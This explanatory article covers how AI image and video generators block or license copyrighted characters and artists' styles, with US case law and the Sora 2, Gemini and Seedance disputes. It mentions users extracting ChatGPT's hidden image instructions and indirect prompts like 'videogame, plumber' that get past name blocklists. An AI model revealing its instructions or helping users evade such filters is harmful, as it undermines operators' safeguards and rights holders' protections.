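# How AI image generators restrict and license copyrighted characters and artistic styles

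## How image generators draw known characters, and what copyright protects

An image generator is an AI system that makes pictures from a written request, an uploaded picture, or both. Well-known examples are Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E. Many of them can draw Darth Vader, Elsa or Mario, which is a legal problem for the companies that run them because other companies own those characters. So the operators block chosen characters, check both the user's request (the prompt) and the finished picture, and steer the model away from certain features. In some cases they buy a licence and allow the character. Some also limit pictures in a named artist's style, meaning the general manner of an artist or studio rather than any particular work.

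Whether such restrictions work depends on how the models learn, and whether they are needed in a given case depends on what copyright covers.

### How a model links words with looks

Most image generators of recent years rest on a diffusion model, a program that learns to make pictures by learning to remove noise from them. Its developers collect captioned pictures, usually from the web and often by the billion. Training then repeats one small exercise:

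1. The computer takes a captioned picture and adds random noise to it.
2. A separate component, the text encoder, turns the caption into a long list of numbers. Captions with related meanings get similar numbers.
3. The model receives the noisy picture and the caption's numbers, and predicts the noise.
4. The computer takes the squared difference between the real noise and the prediction, and adjusts the model's internal settings a little so that the difference shrinks.

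To draw a new picture, the generator starts with pure noise and the numbers that represent the user's prompt. It predicts the noise, subtracts some of it, and repeats until a picture remains. Some newer generators use other methods, but they also learn from pictures paired with text.

Nobody tells the model what a character is. That comes out of the averaging. Take all the training pictures whose captions contain "Darth Vader": film stills, toys, Halloween costumes, fan drawings. The backgrounds, poses and lighting differ from one to the next, so a model that predicted one particular background would do better on one picture and worse on the rest. The helmet is in nearly all of them. Tying the name to the helmet, the mask and the cape lowers the error across the whole lot, so training pushes the model that way thousands of times over. A holiday snap of a street gets no such repetition, and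 its details mostly wash out among all the other streets. (Models do sometimes reproduce a single training picture closely, and duplicates in the training data make that more likely.)

Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar at Emory University, named the legal side of this the "Snoopy problem" in 2023. Copyright protects a character in the abstract, and a model learns best the features that stay constant across poses and scenes. A generator can therefore produce a Snoopy that matches no existing drawing and still copy Snoopy. Interviewed for *OpenAI and Disney just ended the 'war' between AI and Hollywood* (Roytburg, 2025), Sag said the main legal risk lies in the images a generator produces. He thought AI companies had a very strong case that training on unlicensed work is fair use, the US rule that excuses some copying without permission, but that the case weakens if the output contains memorised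 material.

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training pictures three versions of Stable Diffusion need to imitate a face or an art style. Retraining a model repeatedly with more pictures of one person would have been too expensive, so they compared many people who already differed in fame. For each of 400 celebrities, they counted the pictures in the training data, had the model draw 1,000 new ones, and scored the likeness. They did the same for 400 politicians and for two sets of 400 art styles. Likeness stayed low when the training data held few pictures, then jumped at somewhere between 234 and 527 pictures for faces and between 112 and 241 for styles, depending on the model and the set.

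The method assumes that every picture contributes equally to what the model learns, but the outliers suggest otherwise. The model produced a poor likeness of Cacee Cobb although 706 training pictures were labelled with her name, and only six of those show her alone. Verma and colleagues did not test fictional characters, and the models they used are now old. Still, a character who always appears alone on the poster in the same costume seems easy for a model to learn, and the web has far more than a few hundred pictures of Elsa.

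Keeping the studios' pictures out of the training data does not always stop a generator from drawing their characters. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) tested CommonCanvas-XL-C, whose picture-making part was trained only on photographs under Creative Commons licences, by which photographers let others reuse their work. The model drew recognisable versions of Darth Vader, Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob, probably because some of the licensed photographs contain features of the characters. Someone who photographs a fan in a Spider-Man costume can license the photograph, but not Marvel's design. The test produced only a couple of pictures per character, from prompts that named the character, with the setting that makes the picture follow the prompt turned up high. It shows that such a model can draw these characters,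 but not how often it would.

### Why a character appears when nobody typed its name

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that the prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced images of Mario, though nothing in it belonged to Nintendo. The model had learned from captions in which such words appeared alongside Mario's name and picture. Its training data probably contains few other video-game plumbers, so it draws Mario when asked for one.

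He and colleagues tested whether the words that often appear near a character's name can make an image generator draw the character. They had the language model GPT-4 suggest words describing each of 50 characters, and ranked the words in several ways, including by how close the text encoder placed each word to the character's name and how often the word appeared near the name in various collections of text. They then prompted image generators with the top words but not the name. The most effective words were generally those that often appeared near the name in LAION, a huge collection of captioned web pictures like those image models learn from. Words picked from text-only collections mostly did worse, as one would expect if the association comes from the captions.

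The effect varies with the model and the wording, and it remains a concern. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) still tests indirect descriptions and indirect keywords separately from direct requests. This is awkward for operators because a list of forbidden names blocks a prompt containing "Mario" but not one that produces him by accident.

### Ideas are free, expression is not

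Copyright protects the particular way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. In the United States, Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act (official text at GovInfo) excludes any idea, concept or principle from protection, however the author describes or illustrates it. For example, anyone can use the idea of a boy wizard at a boarding school, but Harry Potter, with his scar, glasses and history, is expression.

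A character falls between an idea and the expression of one, since it is always somewhat more general than any one drawing of it. US judges have given more protection to characters that are more fully developed. FKKS's *The Batmobile Is Copyrightable Your Cute and Fuzzy Characters May Not Be* quotes the classic line from a 1930 decision: "the less developed the characters, the less they can be copyrighted". An author who barely develops a character has little more than an idea, which others may use.

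The modern test comes from a case about a car. Mark Towle built replicas of the Batmobile, as it looked in the 1966 television series and the 1989 film, and sold them for about $90,000 each. DC Comics sued. Judge Ikuta (2015), in *DC Comics v. Towle*, wrote the opinion for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and drew three requirements out of earlier cases. To have a copyright of its own, a character from a comic, a television programme or a film must:

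- have physical as well as conceptual qualities, so a look and also something like a role or a personality;
- be drawn clearly enough that people recognise it as the same character whenever it appears, with consistent traits;
- be especially distinctive, with some unique elements of expression.

The Batmobile qualified for copyright protection as a character because it had looked like a bat since 1941, fought crime, always carried the latest weapons, and had a famous name. Towle objected that a 1988 comic had drawn it as a tank. Judge Ikuta compared this to a change of costume, since James Bond is still Bond in swimming trunks. Consistent traits matter more than a consistent appearance. A stock figure doesn't qualify, and Ikuta gave the example of a magician in standard magician's clothes.

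A character that passes the test and is still under copyright is a protected character. Darth Vader, Elsa and Mario would surely pass. The result is harder to predict for less famous characters, such as "Eleanor", the name of the Mustangs that thieves keep trying to steal in the *Gone in 60 Seconds* films. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit thought Eleanor showed consistent and distinctive traits, but left the final decision to the lower court. Ikuta relied on that reasoning for the Batmobile, and it helped shape the test. In *Carroll Shelby Licensing, Inc. v. Halicki* (2025), however, the Ninth Circuit denied Eleanor protection because it failed all three requirements, according to Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Pumps Brakes on Character Copyright Claim over Action Movie Car*. Other US courts may not apply the same test. The losing side asked the Supreme Court in October 2025 to take the case, arguing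 that three other appeals courts take a different approach, as The Fashion Law's *Can a Car Be a Copyrightable Character?* (2025) reported.

### What counts as copying, and who answers for it

A character's copyright holder can stop another work only if a court finds it substantially similar, meaning sufficiently alike in the character's protected features. Similar ideas do not count. The Ninth Circuit applies two tests. The "extrinsic" test compares the works objectively, feature by feature. The "intrinsic" test depends on how similar the works seem to an ordinary audience, which jurors judge by "total concept and feel", according to HHR Art Law.

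That second half, the intrinsic test, troubles some of the judges who apply it. In *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), the Ninth Circuit considered whether a tattoo by the artist Kat Von D infringed a photographer's portrait of the jazz musician Miles Davis. The court let the jury's verdict for Kat Von D stand, but two of the judges wrote separately to question the test. According to IP Update's *Top Gun and all that jazz*, one of them thought it had lost meaningful legal content over time. The test remains the law in the Ninth Circuit. These cases don't set a similarity score above which a picture is unlawful.

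The court skips the comparison when someone admits to copying the whole thing, as Towle did. His defence was that he had copied the cars from the television series and the film, and that those cars looked different from any car in the comics. But the series and the film were derivative works, which are new works that recast, transform or adapt an older one, such as a film of a novel or a plastic figure of a cartoon mouse. Only the rights holder may make derivative works or let others make them. Someone who makes one with permission owns only the original material they added, and the rest still belongs to the first owner. By copying the adaptations, Towle had therefore copied DC's character. Likewise, a character in a generated image is still protected by copyright if the generator puts it in a new scene or pose, or changes it from a drawing to a photograph.

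Copyright also expires. A work whose copyright has expired, or that never had one, is in the public domain, and anyone may use it. Each adaptation has its own copyright in what it added, so the first version of an old character can be in the public domain while features added later are still protected.

Direct liability for copyright infringement falls on whoever makes the unlawful copy, even without bad intent. He and colleagues warn that users may therefore be liable even if they get a character from generic words. Secondary liability falls, roughly, on someone who deliberately encouraged or helped another person's infringement, or who profited from it and had the power to stop it. With an image generator, it is debatable whether the copy is made by the user who types the prompt or the company whose computers draw the picture. Disney's lawsuit against Midjourney is one case in which a court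 may have to decide.

Trademark is a separate body of law from copyright, though people often confuse the two. It protects the names, logos and other signs that buyers use to tell whose goods they are buying. A trademark claim usually depends on whether the public would be misled about who made or approved a product, while a copyright claim doesn't require confusion. A trademark can also last as long as its owner keeps using it in trade, so an operator who concludes that a character's copyright has ended still has to consider the name and logo. Towle lost on copyright because his cars copied the character, and on trademark because his advertising used DC's name and bat emblems to attract Batman fans.

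### From a villain in black armour to Darth Vader

The table starts with a picture of a tall villain in black armour and adds one feature at a time. No court has ruled on this sequence, and the right-hand column is a judgement about where a case would probably stand.

| The picture now shows | Probable position |
|---|---|
| A tall villain in black armour | An idea. Black knights are much older than film. |
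| A long black cape and a mask that hides the face | Still a stock figure, like the magician in standard clothes. |
| A glossy helmet that flares out over the neck | A hint of Vader, though samurai helmets flare too. |
| Large dark lenses and a triangular grille over the mouth | Protection plausibly begins here. Few other sources combine this mask with this helmet. |
| A chest panel with coloured buttons | Hard to explain except as Vader. |
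| A glowing red sword | Vader, to almost anyone who has seen the films. |

Each feature appeared in earlier works, and most are free for anyone to use individually. The rights holder can claim the combination, but no statute sets how many features it must include, and two reasonable juries could differ by one. Counting features would not settle the question anyway, because a figure can lose one and still be the same character. A Vader painted white would probably still be Vader under the reasoning that kept the Batmobile protected when it became a tank.

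The ladder describes pictures, and a prompt can be more general or more specific than the picture it produces. A user who types only the words in the top row may get the figure in the bottom row, for the same reason that a prompt for a plumber can produce Mario. A court would compare that picture with Vader and find the likeness, however generic the prompt was. Conversely, a user who types "Darth Vader" and gets a man in ordinary plate armour has received nothing that the copyright in Vader covers.

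## Choosing which characters to restrict

In most countries, copyright begins automatically when someone draws or writes a character, so there is no full list of protected characters that an operator can load into a filter. The operator has to decide whether to compile the names itself or rely on the characters' owners to supply them.

### Three ways to make the list

An opt-out rule lets the generator draw a character until its owner objects, while an opt-in rule requires the owner's agreement first. An operator can also block characters as complaints come in, without announcing a rule. This resembles opt-out, except that the owner isn't invited to object beforehand and usually finds out when the pictures are already circulating.

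Opt-out takes little effort for the operator because owners do the work. They have to learn that the process exists, find the form, and repeat the request for every character and every generator. With fifteen popular generators, an illustrator with one character has to make fifteen requests and a studio with 200 characters has to make 3,000, though the studio has a legal department to handle them. An owner's silence isn't permission, so an owner who never heard of the form can still sue.

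In principle, opt-in reverses the burden, because the operator must get permission for Elsa before any user can generate a picture of her. But a record of permissions lists only the characters that the generator may draw. To refuse the others, the operator's software has to recognise them, including characters whose owners have never contacted the operator. Elsa is easier to recognise than the heroine of a webcomic with 3,000 readers, and a picture of a fox in a waistcoat doesn't show whether anyone owns the character. A strict operator could refuse everything that looks as if it might come from a book or film, but that would block many lawful requests.

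| Rule | Cost | Speed | Who goes unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Low for the operator. Owners file the requests. | Pictures can circulate from launch day until the owner files and the operator acts. | Owners who don't know about the process or can't keep up with it |
| Opt-in | High for the operator, which must negotiate permissions and recognise characters nobody has told it about. | Immediate, for characters that the software recognises | Owners of characters too obscure for the software to recognise |
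| Reacting to complaints | Low for the operator until a serious complaint arrives. Owners pay for monitoring and lawyers. | Often weeks or months after the pictures appear | Owners who can't monitor the generators, or whose letters an operator can afford to ignore |

Obscurity gives small creators some protection. A model trained on only a handful of pictures of a person usually can't draw that person from their name, and the same is probably true of characters. But if a user uploads an illustrator's drawing of a fox and asks for the same fox on a beach, the model doesn't need to have learned the character in training. Mid-sized creators are probably most at risk from text prompts alone, because they are popular enough for models to have learned their characters but too small to have anyone monitoring the generators for them.

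An operator could spare character owners some trouble by making its own list of characters to block. Before launch, it could prompt its model for a few thousand characters from books, comics and games and block those that come out recognisable. This takes staff time and would still miss characters that nobody thought to try. In the three cases below, the owners took the initiative instead.

### Sora 2: from opt-out towards opt-in

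OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. It faced the same decision about characters as the makers of image generators, and chose an opt-out policy, which left copyright holders to request exclusion. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, the company began telling studios and talent agencies about the process only in the week before.

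*OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* (Jackson, 2025) reported on launch day that OpenAI would also not accept blanket requests covering all of a studio's or an artist's work. Owners had to ask it to block specific characters or flag particular videos, according to *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025). By then, one user had put Ronald McDonald into an episode of the dating show *Love Is Blind*. Disney later agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Blocking those characters would have taken more than 200 requests if each request covered one character.

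Cartoon Brew, a news site for the animation industry, objected to including characters by default unless their owners opted out. The default applied even to owners who didn't know they needed to act. Studios heard about the policy directly, but an illustrator without an agent would have had to learn of it from news reports, which first appeared the day before the launch.

OpenAI changed course within the week. In a blog post, *Sora update #1*, chief executive Sam Altman promised rights holders "more granular control over generation of characters". The controls would be similar to Sora's existing opt-in rule for the likenesses of real people. Owners could specify how users might employ a character, or forbid its use altogether, and OpenAI would try sharing revenue with those who allowed it. Altman also warned that some videos that should be blocked might get through.

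The post doesn't specify whether Sora would generate a character whose owner had given no instructions, which is the difference between opt-in and opt-out. The phrase "similar to the opt-in model" suggests that Sora would not generate the character. But Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI to boost content owners' control for Sora AI video app* (4 October 2025) described the options as including the power to block characters, which owners also have under opt-out. An illustrator who has never heard of Sora could therefore have full protection or none.

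Users soon noticed the change. Eight days after the launch, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported that Sora was refusing many kinds of prompts, including some for characters whose copyright has expired. The refusal message cited "similarity to third-party content". Such refusals would be expected if the company had hurriedly made Sora more likely to refuse by default, without a good list of who owned which characters.

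The new rule had been in place only a short time when OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gave 26 April as the closing date for the app and 24 September for the API, which let other companies' software use the model. Downloads had already fallen 45 per cent by January, according to Axios, though it is not known how much the refusals contributed. Altman had said that OpenAI would work out its approach in Sora and then apply it across its products, so the episode is still relevant to how ChatGPT treats characters.

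### Disney's letter to Google

In December 2025, Disney's lawyers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter. According to TheWrap's *Disney Sends Cease and Desist Letter to Google Alleging Copyright Infringement*, Disney accused Google of infringing its copyrights "on a massive scale" through the image models Imagen and Nano Banana, the video model Veo, the Gemini assistant and YouTube. It named characters from *Frozen*, *The Lion King*, *Moana*, *Star Wars* and other films. Disney said that it had been raising the matter for months, and that Google had refused to adopt any technical safeguards even though its competitors already used them.

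Disney wanted Google to stop copying and distributing its characters, and to introduce measures to ensure "no further outputs" infringed its works. It also wanted Google to identify which Disney works it had used to train its models, and to stop using them. The demand about outputs requires much more than a usual takedown request, which a host can meet by deleting the reported item, such as a video. To prevent all further infringing pictures, Google would have to recognise every Disney character in every pose, even when the user hasn't typed a name.

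Google first removed the videos that Disney had flagged, according to HotHardware's *Disney Hits Google With Cease & Desist Claiming AI Copyright*. A spokesperson also pointed to two tools that Google already offered rights holders. Google-Extended lets a website tell Google not to use its pages for training some AI models, and Content ID compares videos uploaded to YouTube with reference files from rights holders. Neither tool stops Gemini from drawing Elsa when a user asks. Disney can keep its own websites out of the training data, but it can't exclude images on other people's websites, such as holiday photos from Disneyland.

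Gemini continued to draw Disney characters for a while, including for staff at the technology site Android Authority on 13 and 23 December. The site's article *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* reports that Gemini had stopped by February 2026. In the staff's tests, it refused both explicit and subtle requests for Disney's characters, citing "concerns from third-party content providers". The article does not give the number of prompts tried, so the tests show that a block existed but not how strict it was.

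Android Authority also asked for Shrek, who belongs to DreamWorks and NBCUniversal, and got an image of him. Shrek is no less distinctive than Elsa, and copyright protects both. The most likely explanation for the different treatment is that Disney had made a complaint that Google took seriously and Shrek's owners had not. NBCUniversal had the means to complain and was already suing Midjourney alongside Disney. A list built from complaints can therefore omit even very famous characters, and a user who gets a picture of Shrek can't conclude that anyone has allowed it.

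Even for Disney, one of the largest entertainment companies in the world, the block came about two months after the letter, on top of the months of earlier talks that the company described.

### The letters about Seedance 2.0

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released its video generator Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. Users were soon sharing clips of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob SquarePants, and Disney and Paramount Skydance sent cease-and-desist letters within days. Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026) reported that Disney accused ByteDance of treating its characters like "free public domain clip art". Disney also alleged that ByteDance had supplied Seedance with a pirated library of the characters, according to Republic World (2026). This accusation is more serious than a complaint about careless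 filtering, because it would make the characters part of what ByteDance was selling.

By 16 February ByteDance had promised to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised use of intellectual property and people's likenesses, but didn't describe the safeguards. Netflix, Sony Pictures and Warner Bros. Discovery also sent letters, followed by the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios and had never before sent such a letter to a major AI company. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported on 20 February that the association wanted "far more than general statements".

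The studios had good reason to ask for details, because an outsider couldn't tell from "We are strengthening our safeguards" whether ByteDance had added six names to a blocked list or started to check every finished frame. The European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Seedance 2.0 sparks backlash film studio industry over AI generated clips* (2026), published on 6 March, noted that ByteDance had still not explained what it would change.

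The letters seem to have had some effect. VN.ai, a start-up that checks AI systems for copyright infringement, tested 15 popular models and found that the later Seedance 2.5 did markedly better after the studios' demands, as the Russian film site Фильм Про reported in *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*. All 15 models, including Seedance, still drew protected characters at least once when the prompt didn't name them. This is weak evidence that the letters worked, because VN.ai has a commercial interest in finding such failures and a newer model may differ from an older one for other reasons.

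Warner Bros. accused AI companies of a pattern of infringing copyrights first, for the publicity, and adding safeguards once the legal pressure builds, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for systemic infringement*. All three cases fit that order of events, but the motive is harder to establish. Clips of famous characters surely helped to make Sora and Seedance known, but a company that had underestimated the problem would also have added safeguards late. Altman wrote that OpenAI had discussed the question at length before the launch, so the company can't claim that nobody had thought of it. His statement doesn't show that OpenAI expected to reverse itself within days.

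### Owners without a studio behind them

Axel Scheffler drew the Gruffalo, the monster in a popular British picture book. In autumn 2026 he saw AI-generated pictures of the Gruffalo in Silicon Valley and at the Oktoberfest, and said he was "seriously considering" legal action against AI companies (TechRadar, *The Gruffalo's illustrator is 'seriously considering' suing AI companies*). German publishers had already sued OpenAI, according to heise online's *KI-Kopien des Grüffelo* (2026).

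Scheffler is well known, and newspapers print his views on AI. Yet a year after OpenAI promised rights holders more control, he was considering a lawsuit. A moderately successful webcomic artist with the same grievance gets no press coverage and probably can't afford a lawyer, so their realistic option is a company's complaint form.

Under OpenAI's *Copyright disputes*, anyone filing a report must declare, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner. This excludes competitors and pranksters, but also fans who spot the pictures first. OpenAI may pass on the owner's name, the filer's email address and the details of the report to whoever posted the material, so it suggests giving a generic business address. A studio has such an address, but an illustrator working from home may not, and may not want to reveal a private one to someone angry about the report.

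The form also seems to be for individual posts rather than characters. An owner can report a published picture, but can't see those that users make in private chats and don't publish. Even a successful report may remove only one picture of the Gruffalo, and the generator could still produce more. An operator that wanted to serve small creators would need a form that accepts a character's name and reference pictures, and would have to feed them into its filters. It would also have to check that the person filing owns the character, because otherwise anyone could have Mario or a rival's mascot blocked.

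### What OpenAI's written rules cover

OpenAI's published rules for images are more specific about real people than about characters. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (22 July 2025), which predates Sora 2, forbids users to edit images of a real person without that person's explicit consent. It also offers public figures a form to opt out of being depicted by ChatGPT. For characters, it has only a general ban on using other people's intellectual property in ways that violate their rights.

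OpenAI has a separate complaint form, *Trademark disputes*, for names, logos and similar signs. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety report from September 2026, describes the checks the company runs on its current image models. Its *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, cover what happens when a third party makes a claim against a business customer. The table sorts the documents' contents by what a user might want to know.

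| Matter | OpenAI's published position |
|---|---|
| Characters' names | No specific rule. The general ban on violating others' intellectual property applies (July 2025). |
| Characters' looks | No specific rule. The same general ban applies (July 2025). |
| Costumes and props | No specific rule. The same general ban applies (July 2025). |
| Logos | The general ban, plus a complaint form for trademark owners, who can upload an example of the mark (undated). |
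| Uploaded pictures | Software checks every uploaded picture against OpenAI's policies before generation (September 2026). The editing rule covers real people and does not mention characters (July 2025). |
| The user's responsibility | Users must follow the policies (July 2025). OpenAI covers API customers against intellectual property claims over outputs, with an exception that depends on what they or their users "knew or should have known" (November 2026). |

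A general ban of this kind is safe for a company to write, but it doesn't help users recognise a violation. A parent who wants a birthday card with Elsa on it, or a costume shop that wants "a space villain with a black helmet", may not be able to tell whether the request is allowed. They would have to know whether the character has its own copyright, whether that copyright is still running, and how similar the picture will turn out. The company can look at the finished picture before deciding, while the user has to decide before it is made.

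The promise to business customers has a similar difficulty. A customer who typed "Darth Vader" would struggle to argue that the likeness was a surprise. One who asked for a plumber in a video game and got Mario could argue this more plausibly, but only until somebody at the firm recognises him in the picture.

OpenAI's checks are probably stricter than its written rule, but it publishes no figures that would let outsiders judge them. Its safety report breaks down test results for sexual content, hate, violence, extremism, self-harm, politics, abuse and wrongdoing, plus a remaining group that includes religious figures and compromising pictures of real people. It has no category for copyright or characters. OpenAI may well run such tests and keep the results private, since a list of weak spots would help people get round the filters. For now, rights holders can only find out whether OpenAI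 blocks a given character by trying to generate it.

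## Setting the rule for artistic style

Disney can cite its copyright when it objects to images of Elsa, but an illustrator who objects to images in their style usually has no copyright to cite, because US copyright law treats style as an idea and doesn't protect ideas. Several companies restrict the imitation of styles anyway. Since the law doesn't define these restrictions, each company has to decide whose styles to cover, for how long, and whether a studio counts as an artist.

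### OpenAI's rule from 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 OpenAI was adding its image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the accompanying safety report, describes how the system refuses requests for images in the style of a living artist, supported by a list of blocked names. OpenAI was responding to artists' concern that typing their names could produce pictures resembling their work. The report illustrates the rule with a "Picasso-inspired cat", although Picasso died in 1973.

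The instructions that OpenAI gave ChatGPT probably explain the cat. Users could get ChatGPT to print them, and The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* reproduces the text, though OpenAI had not officially confirmed it. The instructions barred the style of any artist whose last work was less than 100 years old, with Picasso and Frida Kahlo as examples, and allowed Van Gogh and Gustav Klimt. The cut-off was 1923 in late 2023, and it moves forward each year. The style of Claude Monet, who painted until shortly before his death in December 1926, would have been barred then and would become allowed about now.

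A user who named a barred artist still got a picture. ChatGPT was supposed to say that it couldn't reference the artist, without mentioning the policy, and then write a prompt that replaced the name with three adjectives, an artistic movement or era, and the artist's main medium. For Kahlo, the prompt might describe a vivid, symbolic, frontal portrait in oils, in the style of Mexican modernism. ChatGPT also had to replace a studio's name with a description, or delete it if the studio was unknown.

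In March 2025 OpenAI launched a new image generator, built into its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a "conservative approach" to style and a refusal to imitate living artists, in almost the same words as in 2023. OpenAI told reporters that it would still prevent pictures in the style of individual living artists but would now "permit broader studio styles", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*. OpenAI also seems to have dropped the 100-year cutoff, since the addendum mentions only living artists. That wording would again allow pictures in the style of Picasso or Kahlo.

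This fitted a general loosening of the rules. Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at OpenAI, argued in a post that AI lab employees should not decide what other people may create, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. The post did not discuss copyright.

OpenAI used style as a selling point for both image models it launched in 2026. It promised that Images 2.0, released in April, would better capture the defining features of different visual styles, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), from September, advertises a model that is "better at reflecting visual styles" but does not say whose styles it may imitate. Neither OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) nor its equivalent for 2.5 addresses artists' styles. OpenAI may well still refuse requests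 for the style of a named living artist. But people make more than three billion images a week with these models, and an illustrator who wants to know whether the refusal applies has to rely on a statement about a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

### Microsoft, xAI and the lobbying positions

Microsoft chose a form of opt-out. By July 2024, it was telling living artists, celebrities and organisations on its image generator's help page that they could ask for limits on images associated with their names and brands, according to a footnote in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1*. As with characters, the opt-out helps only those who know about it. By contrast, xAI's Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on image generation, The Decoder wrote in 2025.

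The table applies three of these rules, as worded, to four names.

| Name in the prompt | OpenAI's leaked instructions (2023) | OpenAI's stated rule (March 2025) | Microsoft's help page (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, died 1890 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Picasso, died 1973 | Description replaces the name | Allowed | Allowed, though an estate might count as an organisation and object |
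| A living illustrator | Description replaces the name | Refused | Allowed until the illustrator objects |
| Studio Ghibli | Description replaces the name | Allowed | Allowed until the studio objects |

Two other companies have lobbied over whether the law should protect artistic style. Adobe proposed a federal act that would let artists sue anyone who intentionally used AI to imitate their personal style for commercial gain. Google told the Copyright Office that protecting style would "inhibit creativity and impoverish the public domain". Neither company's position shows which names its own generator refuses.

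### Whether to refuse at all

The first argument for refusing to imitate an artist's style is financial. An illustrator's customers are often paying for a look, and a generator can supply something close to it in seconds. People have always imitated successful artists, but doing so used to take time and skill, which limited how many did it. Artists and their organisations made this point repeatedly in comments to the U.S. Copyright Office. They also complained about the use of artists' names. One anonymous artist wrote that on 29 November 2023 the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation.

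However, nobody has a copyright in a style. The legal scholar Pamela Samuelson and colleagues told the Office that a style which can only be identified by looking at several works together is far too abstract to protect. The limits of such a right would also be hard to define. If one living painter owned loose brushwork and melancholy interiors, many other painters would need permission to paint domestic scenes.

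Benjamin Sobel, another legal scholar, thinks this is too simple. He argues that "some of what we call style is copyrightable some of the time", because courts sometimes protect features that recur across an author's works. His argument seems right for very specific features, such as the way a cartoonist draws faces, and less so for a palette or a mood.

A refusal also blocks lawful and useful requests. An art teacher might want new examples of how a living illustrator uses colour, and a satirist might want to mock a famous painter's manner by applying it to a supermarket car park. Neither would normally need permission to draw these pictures themselves. Defenders of the refusal can answer that it applies to only one generator. People can still draw in the style by hand, so Google's worry about the public domain applies much more to a law than to a company's rule.

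They can also say that the teacher may describe the style instead of naming the artist. But this weakens the economic argument, because a customer who wants a cheap substitute can do the same. OpenAI's 2023 instructions had ChatGPT write the description itself. A user can also upload one of the artist's pictures and ask for more like it, unless the operator checks uploads too. So refusing a name probably does little to protect an artist's income from a determined user. It does more to stop the artist's name from becoming a label for other people's pictures, which is the better reason for the rule. This benefit is small for artists too obscure for a model to have learned their names.

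In its July 2024 report, the Copyright Office took a position between the two sides. It called the artists' concerns serious and said remedies should be available, but it recommended against covering style in a proposed federal law on digital replicas (realistic fakes of a person's face or voice). It thought existing laws might be enough, including those against passing off one's goods as another's, but left open the possibility of reconsidering if they weren't.

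The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, released in pre-publication form in May 2025, gives operators a more self-interested reason to restrict style imitation. It lists instructions against imitating living artists among the safeguards that AI companies use. The Office thinks that when such safeguards actually prevent infringing pictures, one of the four factors in a fair use defence of training weighs less heavily against the company. A picture that borrows only a style isn't infringing, so a style refusal helps on this factor only when it also stops copies of particular works.

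Style matters more directly to another factor, the effect on the market for the original work. The Office wrote that "stylistic imitation made possible by its use in training may impact the creator's market", even when the picture isn't substantially similar to any one work. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler pointed out that this idea appears in neither controlling case law nor the Copyright Act. Public Knowledge's *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office's Report on AI* attacked the wider theory of "market dilution" behind it, arguing that a creative writing class also reads novels and then produces competitors to them. The comparison leaves out scale, which was the artists' original complaint, but it's a fair objection to stretching copyright into a general protection from competition. An expert interviewed by GZERO Media took a narrower view that seems easier to defend. He thought the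 market effect could count for much more if a company optimised and marketed its model to imitate one author.

### Studio Ghibli and its living co-founder

The hardest case for OpenAI's studio exception came within days of the March 2025 launch, when users began turning selfies, family photos and memes into stills from imaginary Studio Ghibli films. The images used the Japanese company's palette, which the University of Sydney's *ChatGPT's Studio Ghibli-style images show its creative power* (2025) describes as soft pastel. OpenAI largely encouraged the users, and Altman changed his X profile picture to a Ghibli-style portrait (Fortune, 2025). The White House's account joined in on 28 March.

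Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded Ghibli and directed most of its best-known films, is alive. 404 Media's *Hayao Miyazaki, Who Said AI Is 'Insult to Life Itself'* traced the remark in its headline to a 2016 documentary, so he wasn't talking about ChatGPT, but he was clearly critical of AI.

OpenAI's stated rule produced opposite results for two prompts that ask for nearly the same picture. ChatGPT refused to redo an uploaded picture in the style of Hayao Miyazaki, according to a Mashable article reposted by Tech Trends Global (2025). Requests for Studio Ghibli style often succeeded. In its own tests, The Decoder got some pictures and some copyright warnings, and suspected that the warnings were a quirk of the language model rather than a deliberate restriction.

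There is a case for treating studios differently. Hundreds of people make an animated film, and no single illustrator loses commissions when a stranger imitates the result. Ghibli's films also don't all look like Miyazaki's. Isao Takahata's *The Tale of the Princess Kaguya*, for example, looks like charcoal and watercolour. But people who asked for Ghibli selfies got the round faces and pale skies of Miyazaki's films, so in practice they were using the studio's name to get a living artist's style.

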